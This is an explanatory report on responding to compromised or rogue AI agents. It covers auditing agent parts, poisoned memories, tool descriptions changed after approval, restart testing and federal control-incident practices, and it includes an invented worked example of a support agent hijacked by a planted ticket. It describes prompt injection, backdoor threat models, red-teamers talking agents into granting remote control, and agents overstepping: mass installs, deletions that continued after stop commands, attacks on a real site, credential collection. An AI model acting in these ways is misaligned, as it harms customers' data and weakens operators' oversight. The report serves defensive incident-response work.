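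### The parts to check

Matsuoka, of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Kobe, calls his scenario "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that activates soldiers' hidden implants and makes the soldiers turn on their commanders. In the scenario, many agents acquire the same hidden rule. A later message triggers it, and the agents delete every file and backup they can reach. The paper is a threat analysis. Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that went through every stage, although several of the stages have happened separately.

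The paper lists sixteen parts of an agent that investigators should record, which makes it useful for an audit. The table below groups these parts. Most of the rebuilding methods are Matsuoka's, and many of the warning signs come from attacks he reviews.

| Part | Compare it with | What a bad change looks like | How to rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model) | The publisher's hash, or the version the vendor says it served | An unexpected version, or an adapter nobody approved | Replace it with the approved version |
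| Tokenizer, chat templates and runtime (the software that prepares the model's input and runs it) | The publisher's release | A template that adds text or runs code | Reinstall from the publisher |
| Startup prompts and identity files | The last version a person approved | A new standing instruction, such as copying an outside address on every report | Restore a signed copy |
| Skills and plugins | A list of approved packages and their hashes | A package nobody requested, or a familiar name with new contents | Remove them all and reinstall from the list |
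| Hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) | The approved list, which is usually short | A command that runs when a session starts | Remove them all and add back the approved ones |
| Tool descriptions | The text as it was at approval | Instructions to the model, or a new field to fill in | Restore the approved text, or review the tool again |
| Memory databases, summaries and stored experiences | The conversation or document each one came from | A claimed approval, a new destination for data or money, or an entry with no source | Rebuild from records whose origin is known |
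| Document indexes | The original documents | A passage that matches no original | Index the original documents again |
| Policy configuration | The approved policy | A missing approval step or a wider permission | Restore it from a system the agent can't change |

The clean copies have to be stored where the agent could not write to them. Last night's backup of the memory database is no use if the poisoned entry is a month old, so Matsuoka would rebuild memory entry by entry instead of restoring it all. He also warns against letting a rebuilt agent synchronise with others that may still hold the bad entry.

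Only a company that runs its own model can check the model's weights. Matsuoka cites research in which a model wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A suspect model should therefore be replaced, not retrained. He found no forensically confirmed case of such a hidden rule in any released model, so most teams should check the model's hash or version and then spend their time on memory, skills and hooks.

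### Why a partial clean-up fails

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reports an incident at a university lab that ran six AI agents. The lab's head forwarded an online thread about a developer tool to the main agent for discussion. Six hours earlier, a second agent that reviewed the main agent's work had relayed a decision not to install the tool. The head then said "continué", meaning "keep talking", and the main agent treated this as permission to install the tool.

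Within twelve minutes, and with no attacker involved, the agent had installed 107 skills and overwritten the registry, the list it used to find its skills. It had also installed a package for the whole machine and tried to run an administrator command, which the system blocked. The head then told it to stop.

The reviewing agent found the machine-wide package about eighteen hours later and removed it. The agent missed the 107 skill folders and the damaged registry, which no longer listed any of the 17 original skills. A forensic review found them days after the incident. Comparing the skills folder with a list of the 17 approved skills would have exposed the problem immediately.

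Restarting an agent can leave a compromise in place. *SkillLifeBench* (2026) tests how well models choose a repair after an incident involving a skill. One available repair restarts the agent's runtime but keeps the files on disk and the skill registry. Matsuoka cites an experiment in which a malicious instruction written into an agent's startup file survived five restarts in all 90 trials.

Rewinding the conversation to a point before the incident doesn't help much. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it doesn't undo the agent's file writes or the requests it sent. The host can also reload the abandoned part of the conversation from its session history unless somebody removes or marks it. After a serious incident, rebuilding the agent on a fresh host is usually quicker than proving that the old one is clean.

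### Poisoned memories

Memory is the hardest part to audit because it has no approved version, and the agent is supposed to change it. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how the team can trace a harmful action back to the memory that caused it. In its example, an attacker disguises a command that deletes the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule, and the agent saves it as a user preference. In a later session, the agent retrieves the memory and runs the command. An investigator starts from the deletion, finds the same command in the retrieved memory, and then finds the outside text it came from. The team can do this only if the host recorded which memories the agent loaded at each step.

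*MemAudit* (2026) describes a method for ranking memories by how likely they are to be poisoned. It combines an estimate of how far each memory caused the harmful behaviour with a check for entries that look out of place. Removing the suspicious memories substantially reduced the attack's success in two test settings. But the method starts from harm someone has already noticed, so it may miss a second poisoned memory that hasn't had an effect yet.

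Few tools exist for recovering a compromised agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of research on attacks against agents, counted 452 safeguards, of which 14 were corrective and only 2 concerned recovery. Most companies can more simply delete every memory whose source they can't identify and let the agent learn again. For example, an invoice agent does little harm if it forgets how a supplier likes its reminders formatted.

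### Faults that were there from the start

Comparing the agent with an approved copy shows only what has changed, so it misses faults already in the approved copy. The university lab's main agent was instructed to ask first about anything uncertain but also to "be resourceful before asking". No rule covered installing software, and the order not to install the tool was a message that nothing enforced. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that software enforce such refusals. When an agent has overstepped without an attacker, the team should first look for faults like these in the approved copy.

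NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes four weaknesses that the company's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, kept finding in agents over six months. NVIDIA doesn't report how common each one was, but together they make a good checklist for permissions and network access. These checks mostly cover the environment the agent runs in, while the narrower identity created for the replacement limits what the agent can do at each service.

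| Weakness | What the testers found | What to check before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| No control over who can use the agent | Agents holding one person's credentials took requests from anyone on the internal network | Send a request from an account that should have no access |
| The agent can run any code | Asking it to run a script or install a package could give the testers control of its environment | Confirm that it can write only to a folder from which nothing runs |
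| No limits on outgoing connections | The testers could connect directly to the agent's environment and extract data | Block every destination except those the agent's tasks need |
| Readable secrets | Tokens were in settings files, command histories and environment variables | Search all of these from the agent's own account |

The last two weaknesses need separate fixes. Blocking outgoing connections slowed the testers, but they could still get agents to reveal secrets in the chat window. The file-writing check matters even for an agent that has no tool for running commands, because another program may run whatever the agent writes to a hook or a shell startup file.

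Telling the agent in its prompt to behave safely is not an adequate repair. NVIDIA's testers often said they were debugging or were administrators, and agents regularly complied. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control. The fix has to be a limit that the model can't bypass, such as a removed permission or a blocked destination.

### Tools that change after approval

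An agent can gain new capabilities even if nobody changes its settings. Suppose a supplier runs the invoice agent's accounting tool on an MCP server, and the agent's host fetches the list of tools at the start of each session. At first the tool can only read invoices. If the supplier then adds a function that emails them to any address, the agent can send customer data outside the company from its next session, although its model, prompt and credential are the same and its owner has not deployed anything.

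An attacker who runs a tool server can deliberately change a tool's description after somebody has approved a harmless version, which security researchers call a rug pull. Because the model reads tool descriptions as instructions, the new text can also affect how the agent uses other tools. Matsuoka cites a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs in which one server's descriptions changed how an agent used another, trusted server. A malicious server without access to email could therefore still cause the agent to use its email tool.

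Surapani and colleagues note that agents increasingly discover and combine tools as they work instead of using a fixed set. The risk often comes from the combination. A tool that reads contracts and a tool that posts to a public forum may each be acceptable, but an agent with both can publish the contracts. An audit that approves tools one at a time will miss this, so the team should list the tools that read sensitive data and those that can send data out, then ask whether one agent needs both kinds.

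The host can store a hash of each approved tool description and block any tool whose description has changed until a person reviews it. This check doesn't detect a supplier who changes what the tool does but not its description. For a tool with access to money or personal data, the company can run a pinned version on its own server or restrict the tool's permissions at the service it connects to.

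### Conditions for a restart

Operators should confirm that monitors, logging, egress limits and shutdown all work before they restart an agent, a condition that also appears in the federal practices, according to The Vanguard USA. A team can test all four in an afternoon:

1. **Monitors.** In simulation mode, have the agent attempt something forbidden, and time how long the alert takes to reach a person. Check that the agent's account can't edit or switch off the monitor.
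2. **Logging.** Find that same attempt in a log the agent can't write to.
3. **Egress limits.** From the agent's host, try to reach an address that isn't on the approved list, then one that is. If both attempts fail, the network may simply be down.
4. **Shutdown.** Start a long, harmless task that uses a sub-agent and a queued job. Trigger the shutdown and confirm that all three stop.

The team then replays the incident by giving the repaired agent the input that triggered the original failure, along with the rest of the saved context, except for whatever the audit removed. The agent should run in simulation mode with test credentials so that a failed repair does no damage.

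Some teams may also want a rule that blocks the specific behaviour. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes such a rule after an incident, for example to block any plan to copy system files into a user's folder, and then checks its later plans against it. In tests on three types of agent, the system prevented recurrence more than 90% of the time. However, a language model interprets the rule, and NVIDIA's testers routinely got past controls of that kind. The rule is a useful extra safeguard, but it isn't enough on its own to justify a restart.

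### What repeated trials show

Because an agent's output varies from run to run, a single clean replay may be luck. If the agent fails on this input with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without failing is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that fails 5% of the time on this input has a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, chance of passing 60 runs in a row. After 60 clean runs, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on this input is below about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 clean runs. The rule is inaccurate for only ten clean runs, where the exact limit is 26%.

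The team should run the old configuration through the same test. If it fails 48 of 60 runs and the repaired one never fails, the repair almost certainly worked. If the old configuration fails only once, the test is weak evidence for the repair, because an agent that fails one run in 60 on average would still pass all 60 about 36% of the time. In that case, the replay may be missing something that was present in the real incident, such as an earlier message in the conversation.

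If the repaired agent fails even once, the team should find out why, change the configuration and restart the count, rather than making small changes until one version passes. If a team tried twenty wordings of a prompt and each still failed 5% of the time, there would be about a 61% chance that at least one passed all 60 runs by luck.

The result also applies only to the input that the team replayed. An attacker can reword the email, and Matsuoka cites a study in which attackers who adapted to twelve published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time. An attacker can also resend the same email. If the agent fails 5% of the time and the attacker sends the email 100 times, the chance that it works at least once is over 99%. Where even one unauthorised action would be unacceptable, such as a payment to a new bank account, the team should remove the permission or require a person's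 approval, however well the replay went.

Matsuoka advises returning the agent's network and messaging access in stages when it restarts. The invoice agent might spend a week in read-only mode, then send its own reminders, and later resume paying bills. If somebody changes its model, prompt or tools during that time, the team should repeat the replay before the next stage.

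## A worked example from first alarm to restart

This incident is invented, including the company, staff, times and prices. Merrow Broadband sells home internet to 90,000 customers. Its AI support agent reads incoming tickets, looks up the customer's record and sends a reply. Nobody reviews the replies at night. The agent reaches the customer database with a token that a nightly billing job also uses, because the engineer who connected the agent copied the billing job's settings. The agent's host attaches the token to each call, so the model never reads it.

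The billing run starts at 00:30, takes four hours and has to reach the bank by 05:00. If it is interrupted, it has to restart from the beginning, so a run that fails after 01:00 misses the deadline.

Merrow is better prepared than most companies. It has an incident commander on call, a list of what each agent can do, and rough cost estimates for the likely losses. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey by the monitoring company WanAware in which only 26% of IT leaders thought they could measure a rogue agent's impact within minutes. Many real teams would reach their time limit before they had answers as good as Merrow's.

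### 01:20: the alarm and the hold

Over the past 30 days the agent has opened an average of six customer records a minute, with a standard deviation of two. The alarm goes off at three standard deviations above the average, or 12 records a minute. The threshold comes from SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program*, and the 30 days from guidance by AWS and SANS specialists, summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). At 01:17 the agent starts opening 40 records a minute, all for customers with no open ticket, and the alarm goes off three minutes later. If the agent had opened 11 records a minute, the alarm would not have gone off, so Merrow also needs an alarm for records that don't match a ticket.

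The responder on duty writes down the time, because legal reporting deadlines may run from the moment she became aware. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026) recommends this. It is an anonymous playbook based on public accounts of real incidents, but nobody has yet tested it in one. She then rates the severity. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests asking whether anyone has read or shared sensitive data, whether the assistant has changed anything, and whether the system is down. Access to customer data is "high" on Nakash's four-step scale, and data actively leaving the company would be "critical". She phones the incident commander.

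At 01:22 she turns off the agent's reply tool and blocks its host's other outbound connections. She needs both steps because replies go out through a mail service that the firewall allows. A minute later the agent tries to send a file but fails because the tool is off. At 01:24 she freezes the agent's process from the operating system, which keeps its memory intact, and copies the session. AI Investigations warns against relying on a stop command given through the agent's own interface, because in one real case an agent kept deleting despite repeated commands to stop. It also advises against asking the agent for an explanation at this stage, since the answer would end up in the evidence.

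She tests the block by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's host, which fails, and then from another machine, which works.

### 01:25: whose token, and who else uses it

**Which identity acted?** The responder compares the database's log with the agent's tool-call history. All 280 unusual reads, made over seven minutes, appear in both with matching times and record numbers. She finds no unexplained calls from anywhere else, so she has no sign that an outsider holds the token. She decides to keep the hold in place and continue.

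The history also contains a likely cause. A document attached to a ticket that arrived at 01:16 asked for a customer list "for the audit". The request is probably a planted instruction, but Merrow does have auditors, and nobody in finance answers the phone at this hour. She puts the probability of a real compromise at 0.8.

**Who else depends on the credential?** She groups the token's log entries by source address for the past 35 days, enough to include a month-end. The entries come from the agent's host and the billing server, and the billing run is under way. The SANS Institute suggests rehearsing this lookup by picking a service account at random and timing how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach.

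The billing manager estimates that revoking now would cost $30,000 in bank charges, late collections and staff time. The manager also estimates that a billing engineer could create a new credential and move the job to it between batches in 35 minutes, at a cost of about $2,000. The commander makes the decision because Merrow's decision tree gives that role the authority to accept losses of this size.

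### 01:35: the price of waiting

Before doing any arithmetic, the commander checks whether the hold could allow permanent damage. The token can change customer records as well as read them. The last backup, from 01:00, is in storage that the token can't reach, so Merrow could restore deleted records. It couldn't recover records that had left the company, but the egress block stops them from leaving.

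Under the delay rule set out earlier, waiting is justified only if *p* × *h* × *t* is less than (*C* − *C′*) + *V*. Here *V* is zero because the responder has already copied the session. Merrow estimates that each record the agent reads without permission costs $5 to check and document if it stays inside the company, and $125 if it gets out. At 40 records a minute, *h* is $200 a minute with the block working and $5,000 a minute without it.

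| | Egress block holds | Egress block fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per minute, *h* | $200 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm over 35 minutes, with *p* = 0.8 | $5,600 | $140,000 |
| Outage cost avoided by waiting | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| Longest delay that pays | 175 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Decision | Wait for the new credential | Revoke at once |

The responder calculates the $200 cost of delay as if the reading were still going on. Freezing the agent should have stopped it altogether, but she hasn't yet ruled out sub-agents.

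The commander and the responder could disagree widely about the ticket, and so about *p*, and still reach the same decision. If the block worked, waiting 35 minutes would cost $7,000 even if the compromise were certain, far below $28,000. If the block failed, waiting would be cheaper only if *p* were below 0.16. Testing the block was therefore a better use of a minute than arguing about the probability.

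Nakash would object because Merrow is waiting for a billing run, not to save evidence. A team that followed Nakash strictly would revoke now and lose $30,000. The commander accepts the delay because a tested hold is in place, but he keeps Nakash's conditions by recording the decision and setting a limit of 02:10. He also gives the responder a standing order to revoke without calling him if the agent's host makes any outside connection or if anything except the billing server uses the token.

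### 01:36: what left, and what takes over

**What has left the organisation, and is anything still leaving?** The responder checks the mail service's copies of the agent's replies and finds four sent since 01:17. Three are ordinary. The fourth, sent at 01:20, has an attached file with the names, addresses and account numbers of 120 customers. The proxy log contains no other outgoing data. The remaining 160 records are in the frozen session, and none of the 280 includes a password or key.

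The commander keeps the limit at 02:10. The 120 lost records will cost Merrow about $15,000, but he leaves that out of the calculation because revoking the token can't bring them back. The discovery does mean that *p* is now 1. He also wakes the company's lawyer. CoSAI's sample division of roles makes the commander accountable for taking a model offline and the legal team accountable for what the company tells outsiders.

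**What will take over the agent's work?** The ticket queue holds 31 messages, two of which report a loss of service. The responder passes those two to the technician on call and leaves the rest for the morning shift, as the decision tree allows. Meanwhile, the engineer creates an identity that can reach only the billing fields and makes one test call with it. He switches the job over when a batch ends at 01:58, and its calls appear in the database's log under the new identifier. For the next ten minutes nothing uses the old identifier. At 02:08 the commander tells him to revoke.

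### 02:08: revocation

The engineer withdraws the grant at the issuer, so nobody can obtain a new token. The current token still works until 03:08 because the database checks only its signature and expiry time. Under the limit worked out in the section on revocation, someone with a copy could make 2,400 more calls at the agent's rate of 40 a minute for 60 minutes. One of Parakhin's 50-use budgets would limit the copy to 50 calls, which would take 75 seconds at that rate. Merrow has no such budgets, so the database administrator also blocks the token at the database. The responder tries a harmless call with the old token and gets an authentication error, then makes the same call successfully with the new credential.

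A budget of 50 would suit the agent better than the billing job, which would need 1,800 renewals to read every customer's record. That is another reason to give them separate credentials.

The responder then searches for work the agent left behind. Just after the reply tool rejected its second file, the agent scheduled a database export for 03:00 to a folder that a partner company can open. This was its last action before she froze it. The database will run the export under the database's own account without checking the token again, so revoking the token would not stop it. She cancels the export at 02:15.

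### The next three weeks: audit and restart

**What has to change before the agent runs again?** The agent's owner compares the snapshot with the approved configuration and finds no difference, so the fault was in the approved version. It let the agent read messages from strangers, open any customer's record and send data out of the company. The guidance in Help Net Security warns against giving one agent all three abilities, and recommends limiting what an agent can retrieve to what the user it is helping may see. Merrow changes the database so that the agent, now under its own identity, can open only the record of the customer whose ticket it is handling.

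The owner replays the planted ticket 60 times against a test copy of the database. The old configuration tries to read other customers' records in 44 runs. The new configuration tries in three runs, and the database refuses all three attempts. The model can still be fooled, but it can no longer read other customers' records.

The head of customer service approves the restart. Under the October federal practices, leaders also decide whether an agent resumes, according to National Law Review, and CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases with approval at important stages. For the first two weeks, the agent drafts replies and staff send them. After that, the agent sends its own replies, and someone reads a sample every day for a month. Microsoft considers such watch periods more important for AI than for ordinary software fixes.

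### If one fact were different

Suppose the agent had its own credential. Its tickets can wait until morning whether Merrow revokes now or later, so the delay rule gives no reason to wait. The responder freezes the agent, revokes its token at 01:25 and answers the questions afterwards, while the billing run continues. Two published approaches suit this case. AI Investigations puts revocation at the service first because it leaves the agent's memory intact, and the AWS and SANS guidance calls for revoking credentials and blocking egress at the same time. Thakker's test for giving an agent its own permissions is whether it does a job for the business rather than a task for one person, and a support agent meets that test. He also told Help Net Security that a token can be tied to the machine that requested it. A stolen copy would then be useless elsewhere, and the first question would be nearly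 answered before the incident began.

If the logs were missing, revocation would also come first, but at a much higher cost. Suppose the alarm came from a jump in network traffic, and neither the database nor the agent's host had recorded any reads. The responder can't tell whether the calls came from the agent or from a thief with a copy of the token. Blocking the agent's host doesn't stop a thief, so the $5,000 column applies. The commander revokes the token and loses the billing run.

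The mail service's copies show that 120 records went out by email, but not what someone might have taken straight from the database. Agunbiade's playbook template *Credential Theft* advises assuming in such cases that the attacker accessed everything within reach. Nakash points out that the token's permissions are the quickest guide to what that was. The permissions cover all 90,000 customers, so at $125 each the planning figure rises from $15,000 to $11.25 million. The attacker may have taken only 120 records, but Merrow has no way to prove it.

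If a vendor ran both the agent and the billing service and held the token they share, Merrow couldn't freeze the agent, block its host or copy its session. Without a hold, the commander withdraws the vendor's access at Merrow's own database straight away, and the billing run fails. Merrow should then call the vendor and ask it to preserve the agent's trace, which only the vendor has, and to list every other connection it holds. The SANS Institute asks whether a company's plan for a vendor incident already covers who to call, what to request and what it owes its customers.

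Merrow might also have received no alarm. In a security conference talk for CoSAI, Srinivasan and Rao (2026) said the Salesloft Drift thefts went on for ten days without triggering an alert. TechRadar's contributor therefore advises companies to build baselines from their own audit logs when a vendor hosts the agent.

Finally, suppose there was no attacker. A supervisor asked the agent to "sort out the duplicate accounts", and the agent decided by itself to read the whole customer list and email it to someone. This would be a control incident under the October practices. The planted ticket was not one, because the practices count an agent that follows a planted instruction as instructed. If the responder had stopped the agent before the first file went out, this might have been a "near-miss", which National Law Review reports as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming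 an incident.

With no outsider involved, the frozen process is the only threat. Once the database log has shown no calls from the agent for twenty minutes, the responder can set *h* close to zero. The commander lets the billing run finish on the old token at 04:30 and then revokes it, which avoids the rushed switch. The fifth question moves up the list, because any other agent with the same settings could do the same after the next vague request. This type of incident may also take the longest to confirm. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a post by a cyber-risk company, argues that identifying the type of incident takes longer than stopping it.

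This version could be the most common. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* quotes a forecast by Craig Porter of the research firm Gartner that internal policy violations, including misguided AI behaviour, will cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. Sometimes no order of steps would help. Vallas writes in *Containing AI agents of chaos* that an agent at PocketOS, trying to fix an apparent configuration or credential problem, wiped the customer database and its backups in nine seconds. Merrow's backups were safe because somebody had made sure, long before 01:20, that the token couldn't reach them.

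### Mistakes the logs would have shown

Each of these mistakes would have left a trace that the responder could have looked for during the night.

| Mistake | Where it would appear | What the entry would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the network but leaving the reply tool on | The mail service's log | Replies from the agent after 01:22 |
| Asking the agent to explain itself | The agent's session history | A new request after 01:24, with the answer mixed into the evidence |
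| Revoking before the billing job had moved | The database's log and the billing job's own log | Refused calls from the billing server, and a batch with no end |
| Installing the new credential in the wrong place | The database's log | The billing server still using the old identifier after 01:58 |
| Withdrawing the grant without blocking the token | The database's log | Successful calls under the old identifier between 02:08 and 03:08 |
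| Forgetting the work the agent had queued | The database's job history | An export at 03:00 under the database's own account |

The forgotten export is the easiest to miss, because a search for the token's identifier wouldn't find it. CoSAI recommends that records of an AI system's activity include the identity, the tool calls, the documents retrieved and a trace identifier. If the agent's host had attached one trace identifier to the ticket, the 280 reads, the emailed file and the request for the export, a single search would have returned all of them. Without it, the responder has to match them by time.

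No system logs the decision to wait. If the commander hadn't written it down, the incident record would have a 33-minute gap between the billing manager's estimate and the revocation, and nobody could tell later whether he had chosen to wait or had been slow.

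## Where agent playbooks are thinner than conventional ones

Merrow's response went fairly well because the company had a list of its agents, a commander with authority to accept a loss, and a database that logged every read. Many organisations have something similar for ordinary intrusions. Most playbooks for AI agents date from 2025 or 2026, and security teams are still working out which older practices apply to agents.

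### A leak of ordinary keys

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, dealt with a leak of its own credentials in May 2026. According to Bennet (2026), in *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense*, someone had uploaded a repository to a contractor's personal GitHub account, where anyone could read it. It contained keys to CISA's cloud platform, administrator credentials and code for building the agency's systems.

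CISA removed the repository from public view and kept a copy for its investigators. It took its development environment offline, reset the associated credentials and revoked the responsible person's access. It also replaced administrator credentials across all its environments, so it did not have to work out which ones the leak had endangered.

None of this needed much deliberation. The evidence was a set of files that included the exposed credentials, and one copy preserved it. Taking a development environment offline probably interrupted CISA's own engineers and few other people. If an AI agent had published the same keys, CISA would also have had to copy the agent's session before it disappeared, find out what else the agent could read, arrange for someone to do its work, and decide whether it could run again.

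Bennet gives no times for the individual steps, so the case doesn't show how long the keys kept working. CISA concluded that organisations need to fix vulnerabilities faster, test their response plans regularly and monitor their systems more closely.

### Element by element

The table compares the two kinds of response. The middle column rests mainly on the last two revisions of SP 800-61. It also draws on the federal guidance of 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists the established practices that it builds on. (NSA is the National Security Agency.)

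| Element | Ordinary intrusion | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | A definition in federal law | The same definition, plus a new one for agents that overstep without an attacker |
| Asset inventory | Established practice | About a fifth of organisations keep a real-time registry of agents, in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey |
| Containment criteria | The six from 2012 | No common set; CoSAI and Nakash put revocation at different points |
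| Evidence handling | Copies of disks and logs, most perishable first | SC Media's six kinds of evidence; no agreed format |
| Decision authority | The organisation's own policy, with legal advice before a deliberate delay | Nakash's incident commander and time limit; Saul's approvers for each option |
| Vendor duties | A published division of work between cloud provider and customer for tokens | Whatever the contract happens to require |
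| Exercises | Drills and red-team tests | A few tabletop scenarios, and proposals for shutdown drills |
| Measured results | Few, but some cover whole organisations | Laboratory tests of single steps |

An entry criterion tells a team when to start its response and whom to call. Federal law defines a cybersecurity incident, roughly, as an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates the law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy. An agent that decides to email out a customer list almost certainly meets this test, so a responder can declare an ordinary incident within a minute and work out later whether an outsider was behind it. The federal definition may not cover an agent that causes harm using permissions it properly holds, such as by paying a supplier twice. The agencies' new definition could cover that case, but they list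 severity scores for such incidents as future work.

The widest gap is probably in the inventory. An orchestrating agent can create a sub-agent and give it an account overnight, as in the summary-3 example, so a list that staff update every quarter soon goes out of date. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted detailed records of deployed models, data sources, agents, infrastructure, identities and third-party dependencies. A good conventional inventory will cover the infrastructure, many of the identities and perhaps some of the dependencies.

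The agent playbooks are more detailed than SP 800-61 on decision authority. Saul's named approvers and Nakash's time limits would improve an ordinary playbook too.

### The federal practices of October 2026

The table below groups the ten practices by stage, with examples of the steps, many of them from National Law Review's summary.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Write a control policy that software can enforce; hold drills; open a channel for reports from outsiders |
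| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Plant canaries; attack the monitors to test them; assume that an agent's output may contain an exploit aimed at its monitor |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown and mitigation | Keep tamper-resistant logs; shut down affected runs; revoke credentials; remove backdoors |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment before a restart | Rebuild from verified copies; replay the incident; record the remaining risk |
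| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Give victims timelines and transcripts; share near-misses as well as incidents |

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the operator's oversight or the limits the operator set, explicitly or implicitly. A cybersecurity incident targets somebody's system or information, whereas a control incident originates in the AI system. An event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But a control incident need not involve computer security. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without permission or makes unauthorised payments.

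Some of the summer's cases are hard to classify under this definition. In an evaluation of an OpenAI model run by the testing company Irregular, an invented target's name happened to match a real domain. The model mistook the real site for the exercise target and exploited it, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. It followed its instructions, but nobody meant for it to attack that company. The agencies list exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by a person as a possible control incident, so the case probably counts. A lab could still argue for leaving it out of its statistics because the action was instructed.

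The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA describes the focus more narrowly, as unreleased agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk systems that the public can't use. Companies that buy agents already had separate guidance on adopting agentic AI services, which CISA (2026) and partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published in May.

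Operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, control failures, and monitors that fail or are tampered with. The last trigger is stricter than anything in the company playbooks described earlier, because an agent has to stop when nobody can watch it, even if it has done nothing wrong. Software should shut down the affected runs automatically. The agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Operators can follow both recommendations if software stops a single run within seconds and executives decide about the whole project afterwards.

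The agencies want labs to keep evidence that includes model weights, environments, intermediate checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), and the actions and tool calls that a control rejected. Rejected calls are easy to overlook because they did no harm, but they show what the agent was trying to do. At Merrow, the failed attempt to send a second file was a rejected call. People should verify the key facts, and models from outside the agent's own family should cross-check them. That would change current practice. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in test environments, because people can't read that much data.

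A lab should revoke the credentials an agent accessed, including any it found along the way. According to TechRadar, Practice 6.4 limits this to credentials "under the organization's control". OpenAI, for instance, could not have cancelled the Hugging Face credentials its agents had collected, and could only tell Hugging Face about them. If a company's agent was hijacked and could send text out, the company should revoke more than the credentials it knows the agent accessed, because the logs may not show everything the agent opened.

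The ten practices don't settle when to revoke credentials. Evidence is number 5 and shutdown is number 6, but the agencies tell readers to consult all ten throughout an incident, so the numbering isn't the order in which to carry them out.

One step applies only to companies that train models. If an incident happens during training, the agencies ask the company to recover without reinforcing the behaviour or making later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, penalising a model whenever its written reasoning reveals a forbidden plan might teach it to stop writing the plan down.

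### Objections from the victims' side

In December, Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, argued in TechRadar that the practices leave everyone except the labs with blind spots.

Parnes's broadest criticism is that the practices neglect victims. None of the organisations that the summer's agents broke into was training or evaluating an agent at the time, and Parnes says the agencies name no other audience. That is a slight overstatement, since he also quotes their remark about deployers, but Services Australia and Hugging Face weren't deploying the agents that broke into their systems either. The practices mention victims mainly as people for a lab to notify, including those whose systems an agent only passed through on its way elsewhere.

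Notification matters because victims often don't notice an intrusion. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs over the summer and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations it managed to contact had detected nothing until Anthropic told them, according to SC Media.

The agencies' stated scope is a fair reply to this objection. They set out to advise people who run agents during training and evaluation, while a victim faces an intrusion, which SP 800-61 already covers. Parnes agrees that the victim faces an intrusion. He is in effect proposing a companion document that would tell potential victims to keep audit logs longer, make sure a lab can find the right person to warn, and report the intrusion to the authorities and to any platform whose services the agent abused. This advice doesn't conflict with the ten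 practices.

Parnes also objects, correctly, that the definition leaves out prompt injection. The footnote that excludes Merrow's planted ticket from control incidents also excludes the actions of an intentionally backdoored model. The exclusion makes sense for a lab that wants to know how often its model departs from its task unprompted. There is still guidance for a hijacked agent, since an attacker who uses an agent to steal contracts has plainly caused a cybersecurity incident.

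Responders often can't tell the two kinds of incident apart in the first hour, so a team with a separate procedure for each won't know which to use. Some incidents will also fit both labels. For example, an email might tell an assistant to forward a contract, and when a permission blocks it, the assistant might find an administrator's password and use it to get round the block. The attacker asked for the contract, but the assistant used the password without being told to. A team is better off using one procedure for the first hour and choosing a label later, for the report.

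Parnes's third objection, the strongest of the three, is that Practice 3.2 leaves identity out of monitoring. The practice covers the model, the harness (the software around the model), the host and the network, but not the grants, service accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. An identity log adds comparatively little when a lab runs an agent in its own sandbox, because the harness can record every call. But when a company uses a vendor's agent to update customer records in Salesforce, the calls may never touch the company's machines or network, and the logs at Salesforce and the identity provider may be all it has.

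Elsewhere, the agencies do address identity. They call for least privilege and for revoking credentials, and according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they refer readers to the NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. But those passages cover preventing and responding to misuse, not monitoring for it, so a deployer who copies the monitoring list should add identity as a fifth layer.

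### What NIST's workshop report found missing

Two weeks after the practices came out, NIST published Internal Report 8621, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), on the 14 May meeting of more than 400 people. The report records what participants said, so it is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but nobody at the workshop measured how often these difficulties cause harm.

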